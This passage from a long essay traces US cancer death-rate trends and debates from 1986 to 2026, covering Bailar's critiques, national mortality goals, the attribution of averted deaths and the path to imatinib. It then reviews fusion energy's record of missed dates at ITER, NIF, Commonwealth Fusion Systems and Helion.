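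In November 1996 the institute and the American Cancer Society announced that the death rate had begun to fall in the 1990s, The Cancer Letter reported. The following May, Bailar published a second assessment, *Cancer Undefeated*, with Heather Gornik, a medical student at the University of Chicago. Bailar and Gornik (1997) adjusted the rates to the 1990 population, so their figures are not comparable with those published in 1986. The rate rose from 189.6 in 1970 to a peak of 203.0 in 1991, then fell by 1.0% to 200.9 in 1994. The 1994 rate was still 2.7% higher than in 1982, so by then the goal for 2000 was out of reach.

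The gap in cancer death rates between younger and older people had continued to widen. Since 1970 the rate had fallen by about 25% among people under 55 and risen by 15% to 20% among older people. Death rates from the main childhood cancers had halved, and Bailar and Gornik credited the decline entirely to treatment. But only 1,699 of the 529,904 Americans who died of cancer in 1993 were under 15, so curing all of them would have lowered the total by 0.3%.

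Bailar and Gornik attributed most of the recent decline to less smoking and earlier detection, and called the effect of new treatments on deaths "largely disappointing". They expected the decline to continue as past reductions in smoking took effect.

The institute had announced a larger fall, of 2.6% between 1991 and 1995. NCI (1997) explained that its statisticians had included an extra year of preliminary data and used the younger 1970 population as the standard. A younger standard population gives more weight to the ages at which death rates were falling fastest, though the overall rate fell with either population. The institute had used the 1970 population for years, so it had not chosen it to improve this result.

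Barnett Kramer, deputy director of the institute's prevention division, agreed that "a corner was turned" around 1991. In The Cancer Letter's *In Aftermath Of NEJM Article, Critic Bailar Declares The Defeat Of Cancer* (1997), he argued that prevention, screening and treatment had all contributed, that many of their effects were delayed, and that past trends were a poor guide to what research would achieve. Richard Klausner, the institute's director, told the President's Cancer Panel that September that cancer statistics have emotional and political as well as scientific power and need extremely careful handling, according to NCI's summary of the meeting.

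Samuel Broder, a former director of the institute, called it "insane" to credit early detection instead of treatment, since "you don't treat somebody with a diagnosis." He was right that finding a tumor early saves a life only if doctors can then remove or destroy it. But if they do so with surgery that was already available in 1950, the new contribution is the screening.

### Did the program neglect prevention?

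Bailar told a television interviewer that the institute spent about four times as much on treatment research as on prevention research, and that prevention should get two-thirds of the money. When The Cancer Letter asked where the two-thirds came from, he called it "a rubber number" based on 40 years of following the field. His estimate of current spending was better supported, since two advocates for community cancer centers had put prevention research at 25% of the budget in 1986, close to the 20% his ratio implies.

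DeVita replied that Bailar had no idea how much went into prevention, and that molecular biology had been the best investment in prevention the institute had ever made. Much of the disagreement was about which research to count as prevention. The discovery of a cancer gene may lead to a drug, a test for people at risk, or neither, so nobody can reliably classify the work when it is funded.

The case for prevention relied heavily on smoking, which caused about 30% of cancer deaths. But doctors had known about that danger for decades, and in 1986 David Mann, a Massachusetts physician, pointed out that this made lung cancer the best example of the failure of prevention as well. The main obstacle was getting people to quit, which depended at least as much on cigarette taxes, smoking bans and social attitudes as on research. Bailar and Gornik admitted that researchers had not yet found proven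 ways to prevent most other cancers. They said it was time to find out whether a prevention program would work, though it might prove as disappointing as the treatment program had.

Death rates abroad also make it hard to blame the way the US divided its research budget. World Health Organization staff reported in 1986 that in 28 developed countries, including the United States, the cancer death rate had risen by 19% among men and fallen by 2% among women between 1960 and 1980. Lung cancer deaths had risen by 76% among men and 135% among women. A different mix of US research grants could not have prevented most of that increase, though more research on how to help smokers quit, begun in the 1960s, might have prevented some of it.

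The charge that the institute preferred flattering measures has better support. In the mid-1980s it promoted a short-term goal of 50% five-year survival and said it had almost reached that goal. Bailar and Smith noted that the figure left out nonwhite patients, whose survival was generally worse, and that it was a relative rate. Only 40% of white patients diagnosed in 1978 were actually alive five years later. Relative survival is a legitimate statistic, but officials used it as evidence of progress without explaining how earlier diagnosis could inflate it. But the institute also published death rates and based its most important goal on them, which allowed outsiders to show that it was failing.

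### Who was right, on the evidence of 1997

Bailar was right that survival rates exaggerated progress, that the overall death rate had risen until 1991 and that the institute would miss its goal. These were the claims that could be checked most directly, because both sides accepted the same count of deaths. (Alignment researchers have no equivalent.)

His argument was weaker when he used the total to judge treatment. If more people get cancer and doctors cure a larger share of them, the death rate can stay flat. Bailar and Gornik thought this unlikely to have happened and "irrelevant anyway". It is irrelevant to whether fewer people are dying, but anyone deciding whether to cut treatment research needs to know whether it happened. They themselves inferred that death rates from melanoma, brain cancer and prostate cancer were rising because more people were getting those diseases. The figures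 available in 1997 could not separate the effects of prevention, screening and treatment well enough to justify a large shift of money in either direction.

The institute's defenders were right that the overall death rate hid real gains among children and young adults, and Doll was right to treat death rates among the young as an early sign of where the overall rate would go. In 1986 DeVita predicted that recent advances in treatment would show up in the death rate early in the 1990s. The rate did start to fall then, but by 1994 it had fallen only 1%, and nobody could say how much of that was due to treatment. The rate fell much further after 1997.

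## Cancer, 1998 to 2026: falling death rates and where the gains came from

The cancer death rate kept falling after 1997. In 2023, the latest year in *Cancer statistics, 2026*, it was 141.4 per 100,000 people, 34% below its 1991 peak. That puts the peak at about 214. Bailar and Gornik put it at 203, mainly because they adjusted rates to the 1990 population, which was younger than the 2000 population the American Cancer Society uses. The rate fell by about 1.0% a year until 2001 and by 1.5% a year after that. The number of deaths is still rising because the population is growing and aging. Cancer killed 613,352 Americans in 2023, almost 5,000 more than in 2022.

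Measuring from the 1991 peak makes the decline look larger. Lung cancer from smoking had pushed the rate up for much of the century, and it was still rising by about 0.5% a year between 1975 and 1991. Extending that trend backward gives a rate of about 198 in 1975, so the fall since the early years of the War on Cancer is closer to 29%. The National Cancer Institute's goal was to halve the rate by 2000, but the rate that year was only a few percent below its 1980 level.

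To estimate how many deaths the decline has averted, the Society's statisticians apply the death rate at each age in the peak year (1990 for men, 1991 for women) to the population of every later year, then subtract the deaths that actually occurred. By 2023 the differences added up to 4.8 million, about 3.3 million of them among men, whose rate had peaked higher and fallen faster. This calculation can't show why fewer people died, because it counts a death averted by not smoking the same as one averted by a new drug.

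Five-year relative survival rose from 49% for people diagnosed in the mid-1970s to 70% for those diagnosed in 2015–2021. Better treatment explains part of the rise, but the old biases still affect survival figures. Survival for pancreatic cancer has risen from 4% to 13% since the mid-1990s, partly because scans now happen to find more of a less aggressive type of tumor that most patients survive.

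### Goals for 2015, 2035 and 2047

In 1996 the American Cancer Society challenged the country to halve the cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015. Pharmacy Times' *ACS Cancer Mortality Reduction Goal Falls Short* reports that the rate fell by 26% (32% among men and 22% among women). These figures come from the Society's own evaluation, published in May 2016, which estimated the 2015 rates by extending the trend of the previous few years. The ASCO Post's *American Cancer Society Report Assesses Progress Against Goals* quotes the evaluators as writing that a goal "only one-half achieved should be seen as a glass half full", and that the best goals stretch the limits of what people might achieve. Goals chosen to stretch those limits are of little use as planning dates.

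Andrew von Eschenbach, who directed the National Cancer Institute from 2002, went much further. He wanted to "eliminate the suffering and death from cancer" by 2015, and in May 2003 he said this was "not a pipe dream", according to The Cancer Letter's *Von Eschenbach Presents His "2015 Goal" As Logical Progression Of Cancer Program* (2003). Even CancerNetwork's *Progress With a Purpose*, which defended the goal, conceded that it "may appear impractical, if not irrational and impossible".

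In 2005 Senator Arlen Specter asked von Eschenbach what it would take to reach the goal by 2010 instead of 2015. *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach*, his reply, put the cost at $4.2 billion over five years, on top of an annual budget of nearly $5 billion. A technology network would take $2.5 billion, and most of the rest would pay for clinical trials and 15 more cancer centers. Under this plan, spending about a sixth more would bring the end of cancer deaths forward by five years, although he added that the goal "may not be fully achievable by 2010". He described useful projects but didn't show how they would end cancer deaths. The fusion planners of 1976 had at least listed the machines they would build under each budget and the results they needed from each machine. A new drug usually takes about a decade to go from the laboratory to approval, so most of the drugs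 that could have helped meet the 2015 date would already have been in development when he set it.

The Society's next goal had a better basis. In 2019 it called for a 40% reduction in the cancer death rate between 2015 and 2035. Its researchers calculated this figure by applying the favorable trends among college graduates to the whole population (American Cancer Society, 2019). Because college graduates were already making this progress, the goal depends less on new discoveries than on extending their advantages to everyone else.

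The current federal goal dates from February 2022, when President Joe Biden revived the Cancer Moonshot, a research effort he had launched as vice president in 2016. The White House's *President Biden Reignites Cancer Moonshot to End Cancer as We Know It* (2022) announced the aim of cutting the death rate by at least half in 25 years. In 1996 the Society had also aimed to halve the rate in 25 years, and the country had only half achieved that goal. Ned Sharpless, then the institute's director, nevertheless called the new goal "a very achievable step", according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI starts to unpack Biden’s Moonshot 2.0 goal*.

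The table compares the steady annual decline that each goal required with what happened.

| Goal | Decline needed per year | Actual decline |
|---|---|---|
| Society, 1996: halve the rate between 1990 and 2015 | 2.7% | About 1.2% a year |
| Society, 2019: cut the rate by 40% between 2015 and 2035 | 2.5% | About 1.5% a year to 2023 |
| White House, 2022: halve the rate by 2047 | 2.7% | 1.5% from 2022 to 2023 |

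If the death rate keeps falling by 1.5% a year, it will be about 31% lower in 2047 than in 2022, and it will not halve until about 2068. One year of data can't show whether the Moonshot has failed. But the Society's statisticians looked for changes of pace and found a single steady trend from 2001 to 2023, with no visible change after von Eschenbach set his goal in 2003 or the first Moonshot began in 2016.

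### The Moonshot and the budget in 2026

The Moonshot's dedicated funding from Congress ended in fiscal 2023, the last of the seven years for which a 2016 law authorized $1.8 billion, according to the National Cancer Institute's *NCI Budget and Appropriations*. The White House's *The Biden Cancer Moonshot* (2025), issued days before Biden left office, still gave the goal as averting more than 4 million deaths by 2047. It listed a proposed limit on nicotine in cigarettes among the administration's actions. The White House pages on the Moonshot are now archived.

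The National Cancer Institute's *FY2026 NCI Congressional Justification* shows that President Donald Trump's administration asked Congress to cut the institute's fiscal 2026 budget by 37.3%, from $7.22 billion to $4.53 billion. Congress instead appropriated $7.35 billion, 1.8% more than in 2025. In October 2026 the institute's director, Anthony Letai, confirmed that it had paid out all its grant money for the year, according to The Cancer Letter's *Letai announces* (2026).

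Researchers struggled even though the total was stable. By January 2026 the institute's payline, the ranking an application needs to be reasonably sure of funding, had dropped to the top 4%. Cancer centers were giving scientists $50,000 to $100,000 at a time to keep their laboratories open, according to The Cancer Letter's *The Directors* (2026). Across the NIH, the number of grants fell from about 64,000 in fiscal 2024 to 56,600 in fiscal 2026, although the agency spent all its grant money. The number fell partly because the NIH now pays for more multiyear projects in full at the start, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report by the AAMC, the association of American medical schools. Funding a five-year project this way uses money that could have paid for the first year of five projects. The number of new and competing grants had nearly recovered by the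 end of fiscal 2026, after falling 19% the year before.

Congress has not settled the budget for fiscal 2027. Temporary funding runs out on December 11, 2026, according to The Cancer Letter's *ACS CAN urges lawmakers to increase NCI funding in next appropriations bill* (2026).

### Dividing the gains

In 1997 nobody could say how much of the decline was due to prevention, screening or treatment. The best attempt so far is *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020*, which covers five cancers. Goddard, Feuer and colleagues (2024) used computer models that simulate successive generations of Americans getting cancer, receiving treatment and dying of cancer or something else. They first ran the models as if medical care had stayed as it was in 1975 (1990 for prostate cancer), then added screening and new treatments as these actually spread.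 For smoking, they compared what happened with what would have happened if people had kept the habits they had before the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on its dangers.

| Cancer | Deaths averted | By prevention or screening | By treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3,450,000 | 3,390,000 | 60,000 |
| Breast | 1,030,000 | 260,000 | 770,000 |
| Colorectal | 940,000 | 740,000 | 200,000 |
| Prostate | 360,000 | 200,000 | 170,000 |
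| Cervical | 160,000 | 160,000 | Negligible |
| All five | 5,940,000 | 4,750,000 | 1,200,000 |

The rounded figures don't always add up exactly. Tobacco control accounts for all the prevention or screening in the lung cancer row and for about 57% of the total. Screening accounts for about 23% and treatment for 20%. Some screening prevents cancer, because doctors can remove colon polyps or abnormal cervical cells before they become cancerous.

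Screening and treatment can prevent some of the same deaths, so the share credited to each depends on which is counted first. Suppose 100 women would die of breast cancer with neither, 80 with screening alone, 60 with new drugs alone and 50 with both. Goddard and colleagues count treatment first, which would credit the drugs with 40 of the 50 averted deaths and screening with 10. Counting screening first would credit screening with 20 and the drugs with 30. Their method therefore tends to favor treatment for cancers with effective drugs, but it still credits treatment with only a fifth of the averted deaths overall.

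The choice of cancers has the opposite effect. The five cause 42% of US cancer deaths, and the researchers chose them partly because effective ways to prevent, find or treat them exist. They left out leukemias, lymphomas and childhood cancers, for which drugs have made a great difference. They also left out pancreatic, liver and ovarian cancers, because the models for them are less developed. The researchers counted lung cancer treatment only from 2014, because earlier treatment mostly relieved symptoms, and did not count the harms of screening, such as false alarms. Their 5.9 million can't be compared directly with the Society's 4.8 million, which covers all cancers but is measured against the peak death rate.

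Treatment has probably become more important since 2010. *Cancer statistics, 2026* cites an estimate that better survival among patients diagnosed at the same stage averted nearly 174,000 deaths between 2010 and 2019. It also reports falling death rates for breast cancer, leukemia, melanoma and kidney cancer even though new cases have become more common. Prevention can't explain why death rates fell while cases rose. Earlier detection may be part of the explanation, but the recent fall in melanoma deaths followed new drugs for patients whose cancer had already spread.

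### Forty-one years from a chromosome to a drug

In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford, working in Philadelphia, reported an unusually small chromosome in the cancer cells of people with chronic myeloid leukemia. It was the first genetic abnormality consistently linked to a human cancer. They could not tell whether it caused the disease, and the stains of the time did not show where the missing piece had gone. Around 1970 other researchers developed stains that gave each chromosome its own pattern of bands. Janet Rowley of the University of Chicago used them to show in 1973 that two chromosomes had exchanged pieces.

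To find out which genes had moved, biologists needed ways to isolate single genes, which they developed during the 1970s. A virus that causes lymphomas in mice, described by Herbert Abelson and Louise Rabstein in 1970, also helped. Like Rous's chicken virus, it carried an altered copy of a normal gene, called *ABL*. By the mid-1980s several groups had shown that the exchange in leukemia patients joins *ABL* to another gene, and that the joined gene makes an overactive protein that keeps signaling the cell to divide. In 1990 researchers put the joined gene into the bone marrow of mice, and many of the mice developed a similar leukemia.

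Chemists at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, later part of Novartis, were by then looking for molecules that could block proteins of this type. Brian Druker of Oregon's medical university worked with them and reported in 1996 that one of their compounds, later named imatinib, killed leukemia cells with the joined gene but spared most normal cells. The first patient took it in June 1998. In the first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in May 2001. Five-year survival for this leukemia has risen from 22% in the mid-1970s to 70% now. Most patients can expect to live almost as long as other people.

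Thirty of the 41 years passed before researchers had strong evidence that the abnormal chromosome caused the disease. Extra money for leukemia research would probably have shortened that period only a little, because important steps had to wait for tools that people were developing for other purposes. In 1971 no manager could have ordered the development of imatinib, since nobody knew there was a protein to block. Once researchers knew the target and had a promising compound, going from laboratory results to approval took only five years.

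Imatinib is an unusually favorable example. A single fused gene drives the early stage of chronic myeloid leukemia. Most solid tumors have many mutations and often become resistant to drugs that block one protein. Chronic myeloid leukemia is also too uncommon for imatinib to have much effect on the national death rate.

Two other advances took similarly long. In 1983 Harald zur Hausen's group in Germany found a new type of human papillomavirus (HPV) in cervical tumors, and in 2006 the FDA approved a vaccine that drew on work at the National Cancer Institute. Studies in Europe have since found that vaccination reduces cervical cancer. Researchers in the virus program of the 1960s had hoped for a cancer vaccine, which arrived about four decades later. Most vaccinated girls were still too young by 2020 for the vaccine to have affected cancer deaths, and Goddard and colleagues did not model it.

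Immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack tumors, came out of research on how immune cells switch on and off. In 2011 the FDA approved the first drug of the current type, for advanced melanoma. The melanoma death rate had been flat for about 25 years, but it fell by nearly 6% a year between 2013 and 2017, partly because of these drugs and others that block a mutated protein. Since then it has fallen by 1.2% a year.

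### Did the War on Cancer pay off late?

Defenders of the War on Cancer often argue that it eventually succeeded in ways its planners could not have foreseen. The history of imatinib supports this. A virus from research on mouse tumors helped others find the gene behind the leukemia that imatinib treats, though the virologists who did that research were not looking for a leukemia drug. But the same argument can excuse almost any program, because if every later discovery counts as a return, however long it takes, no result can show that the money was badly spent.

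The argument also doesn't fit the largest gain well, which came from reduced smoking. The planners of 1971 did not need a surprising discovery to reduce smoking. The Surgeon General had warned the country about the danger in 1964, when 42% of Americans smoked. By 2023, 11% did. Most of those 59 years were spent persuading people to quit, raising cigarette taxes and restricting where people could smoke, and deaths fell later than smoking did.

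### What would have happened without the 1971 Act

Tobacco control would have averted most of the same lung cancer deaths. The institute contributed, for example through a program that helped 17 states reduce smoking in the 1990s, but smoking began to decline before the Act, and the decline depended largely on other parts of government. The Pap test, which accounts for nearly all the cervical cancer deaths averted, had been in use since the 1940s.

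Other rich countries, which had no such Act, also made large gains. *Progress in cancer epidemiology* (La Vecchia, Negri and Carioli, 2021) estimates that the European Union avoided about 4.96 million cancer deaths between 1989 and 2021. That is close to the US total, but the EU's population is about a third larger, and stomach cancer accounts for a third of the EU's avoided deaths. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* reports that the age-adjusted cancer death rate in high-income countries, including the United States, fell by 27.3% between 1990 and 2023. *Progress in site-specific cancer mortality in Canada over the last 70 years* likewise finds that prevention and inexpensive screening had the largest effects on deaths there.

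These comparisons are good evidence that the overall death rate could fall a long way without a law like the Act. They are much weaker evidence about the Act's effect on treatment, because discoveries made in one country are used in others. European patients took imatinib too, and a Swiss company had made it using American findings about the disease. If the Act sped up such findings, it lowered death rates in Europe as well, and comparing American and European rates would hide that effect.

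The Act could account for at most the 1.2 million deaths averted by treatment in the five modeled cancers, plus some of those averted by screening and the gains in cancers outside the study. Its actual share must be smaller, because the institute, drug companies and foreign laboratories would have continued their work without the Act. But the Act and the campaign behind it more than tripled the institute's budget, and much of the money paid for basic research. Some treatments probably arrived earlier as a result, though nobody has established by how many years.

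## Fusion, 1998 to 2026: ITER, laser ignition and private companies

After the United States left ITER in 1998, the remaining partners told the designers to cut its cost by about half. The designers gave up on ignition, and by 2001 they had plans for a smaller tokamak that should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain (Q) of 10, for several minutes at a time. It will not generate electricity. The United States rejoined in 2003, and China, South Korea and India also joined. The partners then argued for a year and a half over whether to build in France or Japan. When they signed the agreement in November 2006, they expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and to make the first plasma in 2016.

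### ITER: a start that stayed ten years away

ITER's managers have since replaced that schedule three times.

| Schedule from | Planned start | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 |

The latest delay moved ITER's start from 2025 to 2034, but the machine will be more complete when it starts than the one planned for 2025. Experiments with deuterium and tritium, the main purpose of the project, were delayed by only four years, from 2035 to 2039. By 2024 most estimates of the cost were above €20 billion, and ITER's managers said the new schedule would add about €5 billion. Nobody knows the exact total, because the members contribute mostly components rather than money and count their costs differently.

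Those parts are one cause of the delays. Each of the seven members wanted its own companies to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so the partners divided up the manufacturing. For example, Europe makes five of the nine sections of the steel vessel that surrounds the plasma, and South Korea makes the other four. The sections must fit together to within millimeters. For years the central organization in France had little power over the national agencies that held the contracts, so a design change could lead to long negotiations over who would pay. The arrangement also makes partners hard to replace. Russia still has a role despite European sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports.

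Poor management made this worse. In 2013 outside reviewers criticized slow decision-making and told the members to have fewer senior managers and appoint a new director-general sooner. Bernard Bigot, who took over in 2015, got more authority over the national agencies, and work sped up for several years.

Then engineers found defects in finished parts. The edges of some vessel sections were the wrong shape for welding, and corrosion had cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields, which keep heat away from the magnets. The team had installed the first module, a vessel section with its shield and magnets, in May 2022 and had to remove it the next year. The French nuclear regulator had already held up the next stage of assembly because it wanted better evidence about radiation shielding. The covid-19 pandemic had also closed factories. Managers also decided to make the inner wall of tungsten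 instead of beryllium, which meant redesigning it.

Assembly has gone better since the 2024 schedule. The team installed the sixth module almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that Europe finished its last vessel section in October 2026. On November 25 and 26, workers lowered the seventh module between two others with less than 5 centimeters to spare on each side. The last two are due to be in place by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The team will still have years of work after that.

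Lack of money explains much less of this delay than of the American delays before 1998, because the members kept paying as the cost rose about fivefold. Most of the problems came from having seven governments design and build one very complicated machine.

### The laser that missed 2012

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore involved only one government and one laboratory, but it still achieved ignition ten years late. Construction began in 1997 and finished in 2009, several years late and at about three times the original estimate of roughly $1.1 billion. The government program for using the laser was supposed to achieve ignition by September 30, 2012.

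NIF's 192 laser beams enter a small metal can, often made of gold, and heat its walls until the can fills with X-rays. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, explained to the Council on Foreign Relations that the X-rays blow off the outside of a capsule in the middle of the can, which drives the rest of the capsule inward and squeezes the fuel. This works like a rocket, but with the exhaust going outward in every direction. If the capsule stays round, a hot spot at its center starts to fuse, and the helium nuclei it produces heat the colder fuel around it.

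Livermore's computer simulations had predicted that this would work at about the energy NIF could deliver. By the deadline, the best shots had released about 3 kilojoules of fusion energy, less than 0.2% of the energy in the laser light. The X-rays were weaker and less even than predicted, partly because some laser light scattered back out of the can. The capsules also had small flaws, and the fine tube used to fill each capsule and the thin plastic membrane that held it in place disturbed its surface. These disturbances grew as the capsule collapsed, and jets of capsule material reached the hot spot and cooled it.

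The simulations contained most of the relevant physics, but their users had to simplify it because they lacked the computing power to follow every small flaw in three dimensions. They had also tested the codes on smaller lasers and on nuclear weapons, where conditions were different. Near ignition, a slightly hotter center produces more fusion, which heats it further, so a small error in the compression can change the predicted energy by a large factor.

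The same sensitivity later helped the laboratory. In experiments reported in 2014, the team released about 17 kilojoules, more than the fuel had absorbed but under 1% of the laser energy. In September 2022, a shot with 2.05 megajoules of laser light released about 1.2 megajoules. The team then adjusted the beams to make the collapse rounder, and on December 5 a shot with the same laser energy released 3.15 megajoules, for a gain of 1.5.

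Wurzel and Hsu report a best gain of about 2.4 by May 2024, and the record of 4.13 followed in April 2025. Tammy Ma, who directs Livermore's fusion energy institute, said in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* that NIF had achieved ignition ten times by May 2026. These gains came from the laser that had failed in 2012, with improved targets, better simulations and slightly more energy, so anyone who concluded in 2012 that the approach could not work was also wrong.

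The lasers' electricity use has hardly changed. They drew about 422 megajoules for the December 2022 shot, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), so the shot released only 0.7% as much energy as they drew. The American Institute of Physics gives a much lower figure for the draw, about 300 megajoules. John Holdren, a Harvard physicist who advised President Barack Obama on science, calculates in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026) that even the record shot would return only about an eightieth of the electricity it used.

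Some of that gap is easy to close, because NIF uses old, inefficient lasers and was built for weapons research. The cost of the targets may be harder to reduce. If a future plant with 10% efficient lasers reached a gain of 100 with 2 megajoules of light, each shot would release 200 megajoules. The plant would turn that into 80 megajoules of electricity and use 20 of them to power the lasers. The remaining 60 megajoules, about 17 kilowatt-hours, would be worth roughly a dollar at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Holdren says a NIF target cost around $10,000 when he last checked, and he thinks a power plant would need to pay no more than a few cents for each one.

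### What stronger magnets change

Investors have meanwhile put billions of dollars into private fusion companies. TechSpot reports that there are now more than 50 of these companies, twice as many as five years ago, and that they raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, compared with $3.3 billion in all of 2025. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded the largest, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), in 2018. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that CFS has raised $4 billion, which the company estimates is about 30% of all the money the industry has raised. That implies a total of about $13 billion, which after inflation is roughly a sixth of what the American planners of 1976 thought a demonstration plant would cost under their reference plan.

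CFS is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. Its main advantage is its magnets. A superconductor carries current without resistance, so a superconducting magnet can run for a long time without overheating. But every superconductor stops working if it gets too warm or the magnetic field is too strong. ITER's coils, made of older superconductors, have to stay within a few degrees of absolute zero and produce a field of about 5.3 tesla at the center of the plasma. High-temperature superconductors, which manufacturers began to sell as thin tapes in the 2000s, still need to be very cold, but they keep working in much stronger fields. SPARC uses them, and its field should reach 12.2 tesla.

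The strength of the field matters because of how fusion power depends on pressure. At a fixed temperature, fusion power per cubic meter rises with the square of the plasma's density, and therefore with the square of its pressure. A magnetic field exerts a pressure of its own, proportional to *B*², and a tokamak can hold a plasma only up to some small fraction *β* of that. Fusion power per cubic meter is then proportional to

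(*βB*²)² = *β*²*B*⁴.

Doubling the field multiplies the power by 16 if *β* stays the same. SPARC's field is 2.3 times as strong as ITER's, which would give it 28 times the power per cubic meter at the same *β*. Its plasma has only about a fortieth of the volume, so the total would be 500 × 28/40, or 350 megawatts. SPARC's designers plan on about half of ITER's *β*, which cuts the total to a quarter, or roughly 90 megawatts. The company predicts 50 to 100 megawatts.

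A smaller machine is cheaper and quicker to build, and one company can build it. Stronger magnets make the plasma easier to confine, but their field also pushes outward on the coils with a pressure proportional to *B*², so the structure has to be very strong. Packing more power into less space also exposes each square meter of wall to more heat and neutrons, which makes it harder to build a wall that lasts.

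### SPARC's margin

Shankland (2026), who works for CFS, sets out the company's case in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*. Its engineers tested their first large magnet in 2021 and have now tested 13 of the main production magnets, with nearly identical results. They designed SPARC for a gain above 10, so they expect to pass a gain of 1 even if the plasma performs worse than they hope.

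This argument is sound, and a formula from Wurzel and Hsu shows how much room it leaves. If radiation losses are small, the triple product a plasma needs at a given temperature is proportional to

1 / (0.2 + 1/*Q*),

where 0.2 is the share of fusion energy that stays in the plasma. For Q = 10 this comes to 3.3, and for Q = 1 it comes to 0.83. SPARC could fall short of its design by a factor of four and still release as much energy as the plasma absorbs. By the same rough formula, TFTR's gain of 0.27 left it about a factor of three short of breakeven. SPARC could survive a mistake that size.

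Its schedule has slipped too. In 2021 CFS planned to complete the machine in 2025. In August 2026 the company's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, described it as "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). That month the company expected to start it "in coming months". This is a short delay for fusion. The company has a much more ambitious date for ARC, a 400-megawatt power plant in Virginia, which it plans to have supplying the grid in the early 2030s. In June 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics, but these papers can't show whether the plant's walls and fuel system will work.

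### Helion and the meaning of 2028

Helion Energy, in Washington State, has set one of the earliest target dates for supplying fusion electricity. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a fusion plant by 2028. Its machines fire two rings of plasma at each other and squeeze the merged plasma with magnets. As fusion heats the plasma, the plasma pushes back against the magnetic field and drives a current in the coils, so the plant doesn't need a steam turbine.

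Over the past year Helion has changed what it says will happen in 2028. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, compared versions of the company's website. In December 2025 Helion still predicted there that its plant, Orion, would begin producing electricity by 2028 and would produce at least 50 megawatts after an initial ramp-up. The company now says on the site only that Orion will "begin initial operations in 2028", without defining the term. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference that 50 megawatts would "in no universe" be in full operation that year. She said the Microsoft contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether that means supplying any electricity.

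Helion has also lowered the goal for Polaris, its current prototype, without changing the date. In 2021 the company expected Polaris to demonstrate net electricity, meaning more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. The goal is now to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which could be any amount. Helion says "net electricity" was poorly defined and caused confusion. Fusion developers do use some terms loosely, but "net electricity" is clearer than the new term.

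Physicists also doubt the design. Helion wants to fuse deuterium with helium-3, a light form of helium, which produces fewer neutrons than deuterium and tritium but needs a hotter plasma. Hot electrons radiate energy away, so the company relies on keeping them much cooler than the nuclei. Karl Lackner, a German plasma physicist, found that the electrons probably won't stay that much cooler in a power plant. Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he said he was pessimistic about fusion electricity in general.

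Helion replies that its machine recovers electricity much more efficiently than older estimates assume, and does so before the nuclei cool. If so, the machine needs much less energy from fusion to break even. One that recovers 95 of every 100 units of energy it uses in a pulse needs only 5 more from fusion, while one that recovers 80 needs 20. Outsiders can't easily check Helion's claim because the company publishes much less than CFS does. Investors still valued Helion at $15.5 billion in June 2026, and the funding round had grown to $500 million by September (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

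### Companies and physicists disagree by about 15 years

About 70% of fusion companies expect private fusion to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s (Banks, 2026, *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn*). Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could produce net electricity by the late 2030s. But he expects the plant to need about ten years of testing, which puts a commercial reactor around mid-century. Holdren would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050.

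Skeptics worry mostly about what happens after a plasma reaches high gain. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, told the Financial Times that experimental machines should produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but perhaps for no more than 20 seconds at a time. Mohamed Abdou, an engineer at UCLA, has pointed out that one failure inside the plasma chamber could shut a plant down for months. Researchers have bred tritium only in the laboratory. These problems were known in the 1970s, and the new magnets don't solve them.

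Companies need an early date to attract investors, who want to know when they will be paid. Among the skeptics, Bécoulet and Cowley work for public programs that compete with the companies for attention and staff, and Holdren says he has not followed fusion closely since 2017. But the skeptics' reasons are specific and easy to check, and they don't depend on SPARC failing. Cowley's estimate for a commercial reactor could still be right even if SPARC reaches a gain of 10 next year.

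### How many years away?

An old joke says fusion is always 30 years away. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested this in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* by collecting 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that stated how far off fusion was. The table shows their summary and the arrival date each figure implies.

| Year | Years away | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
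| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

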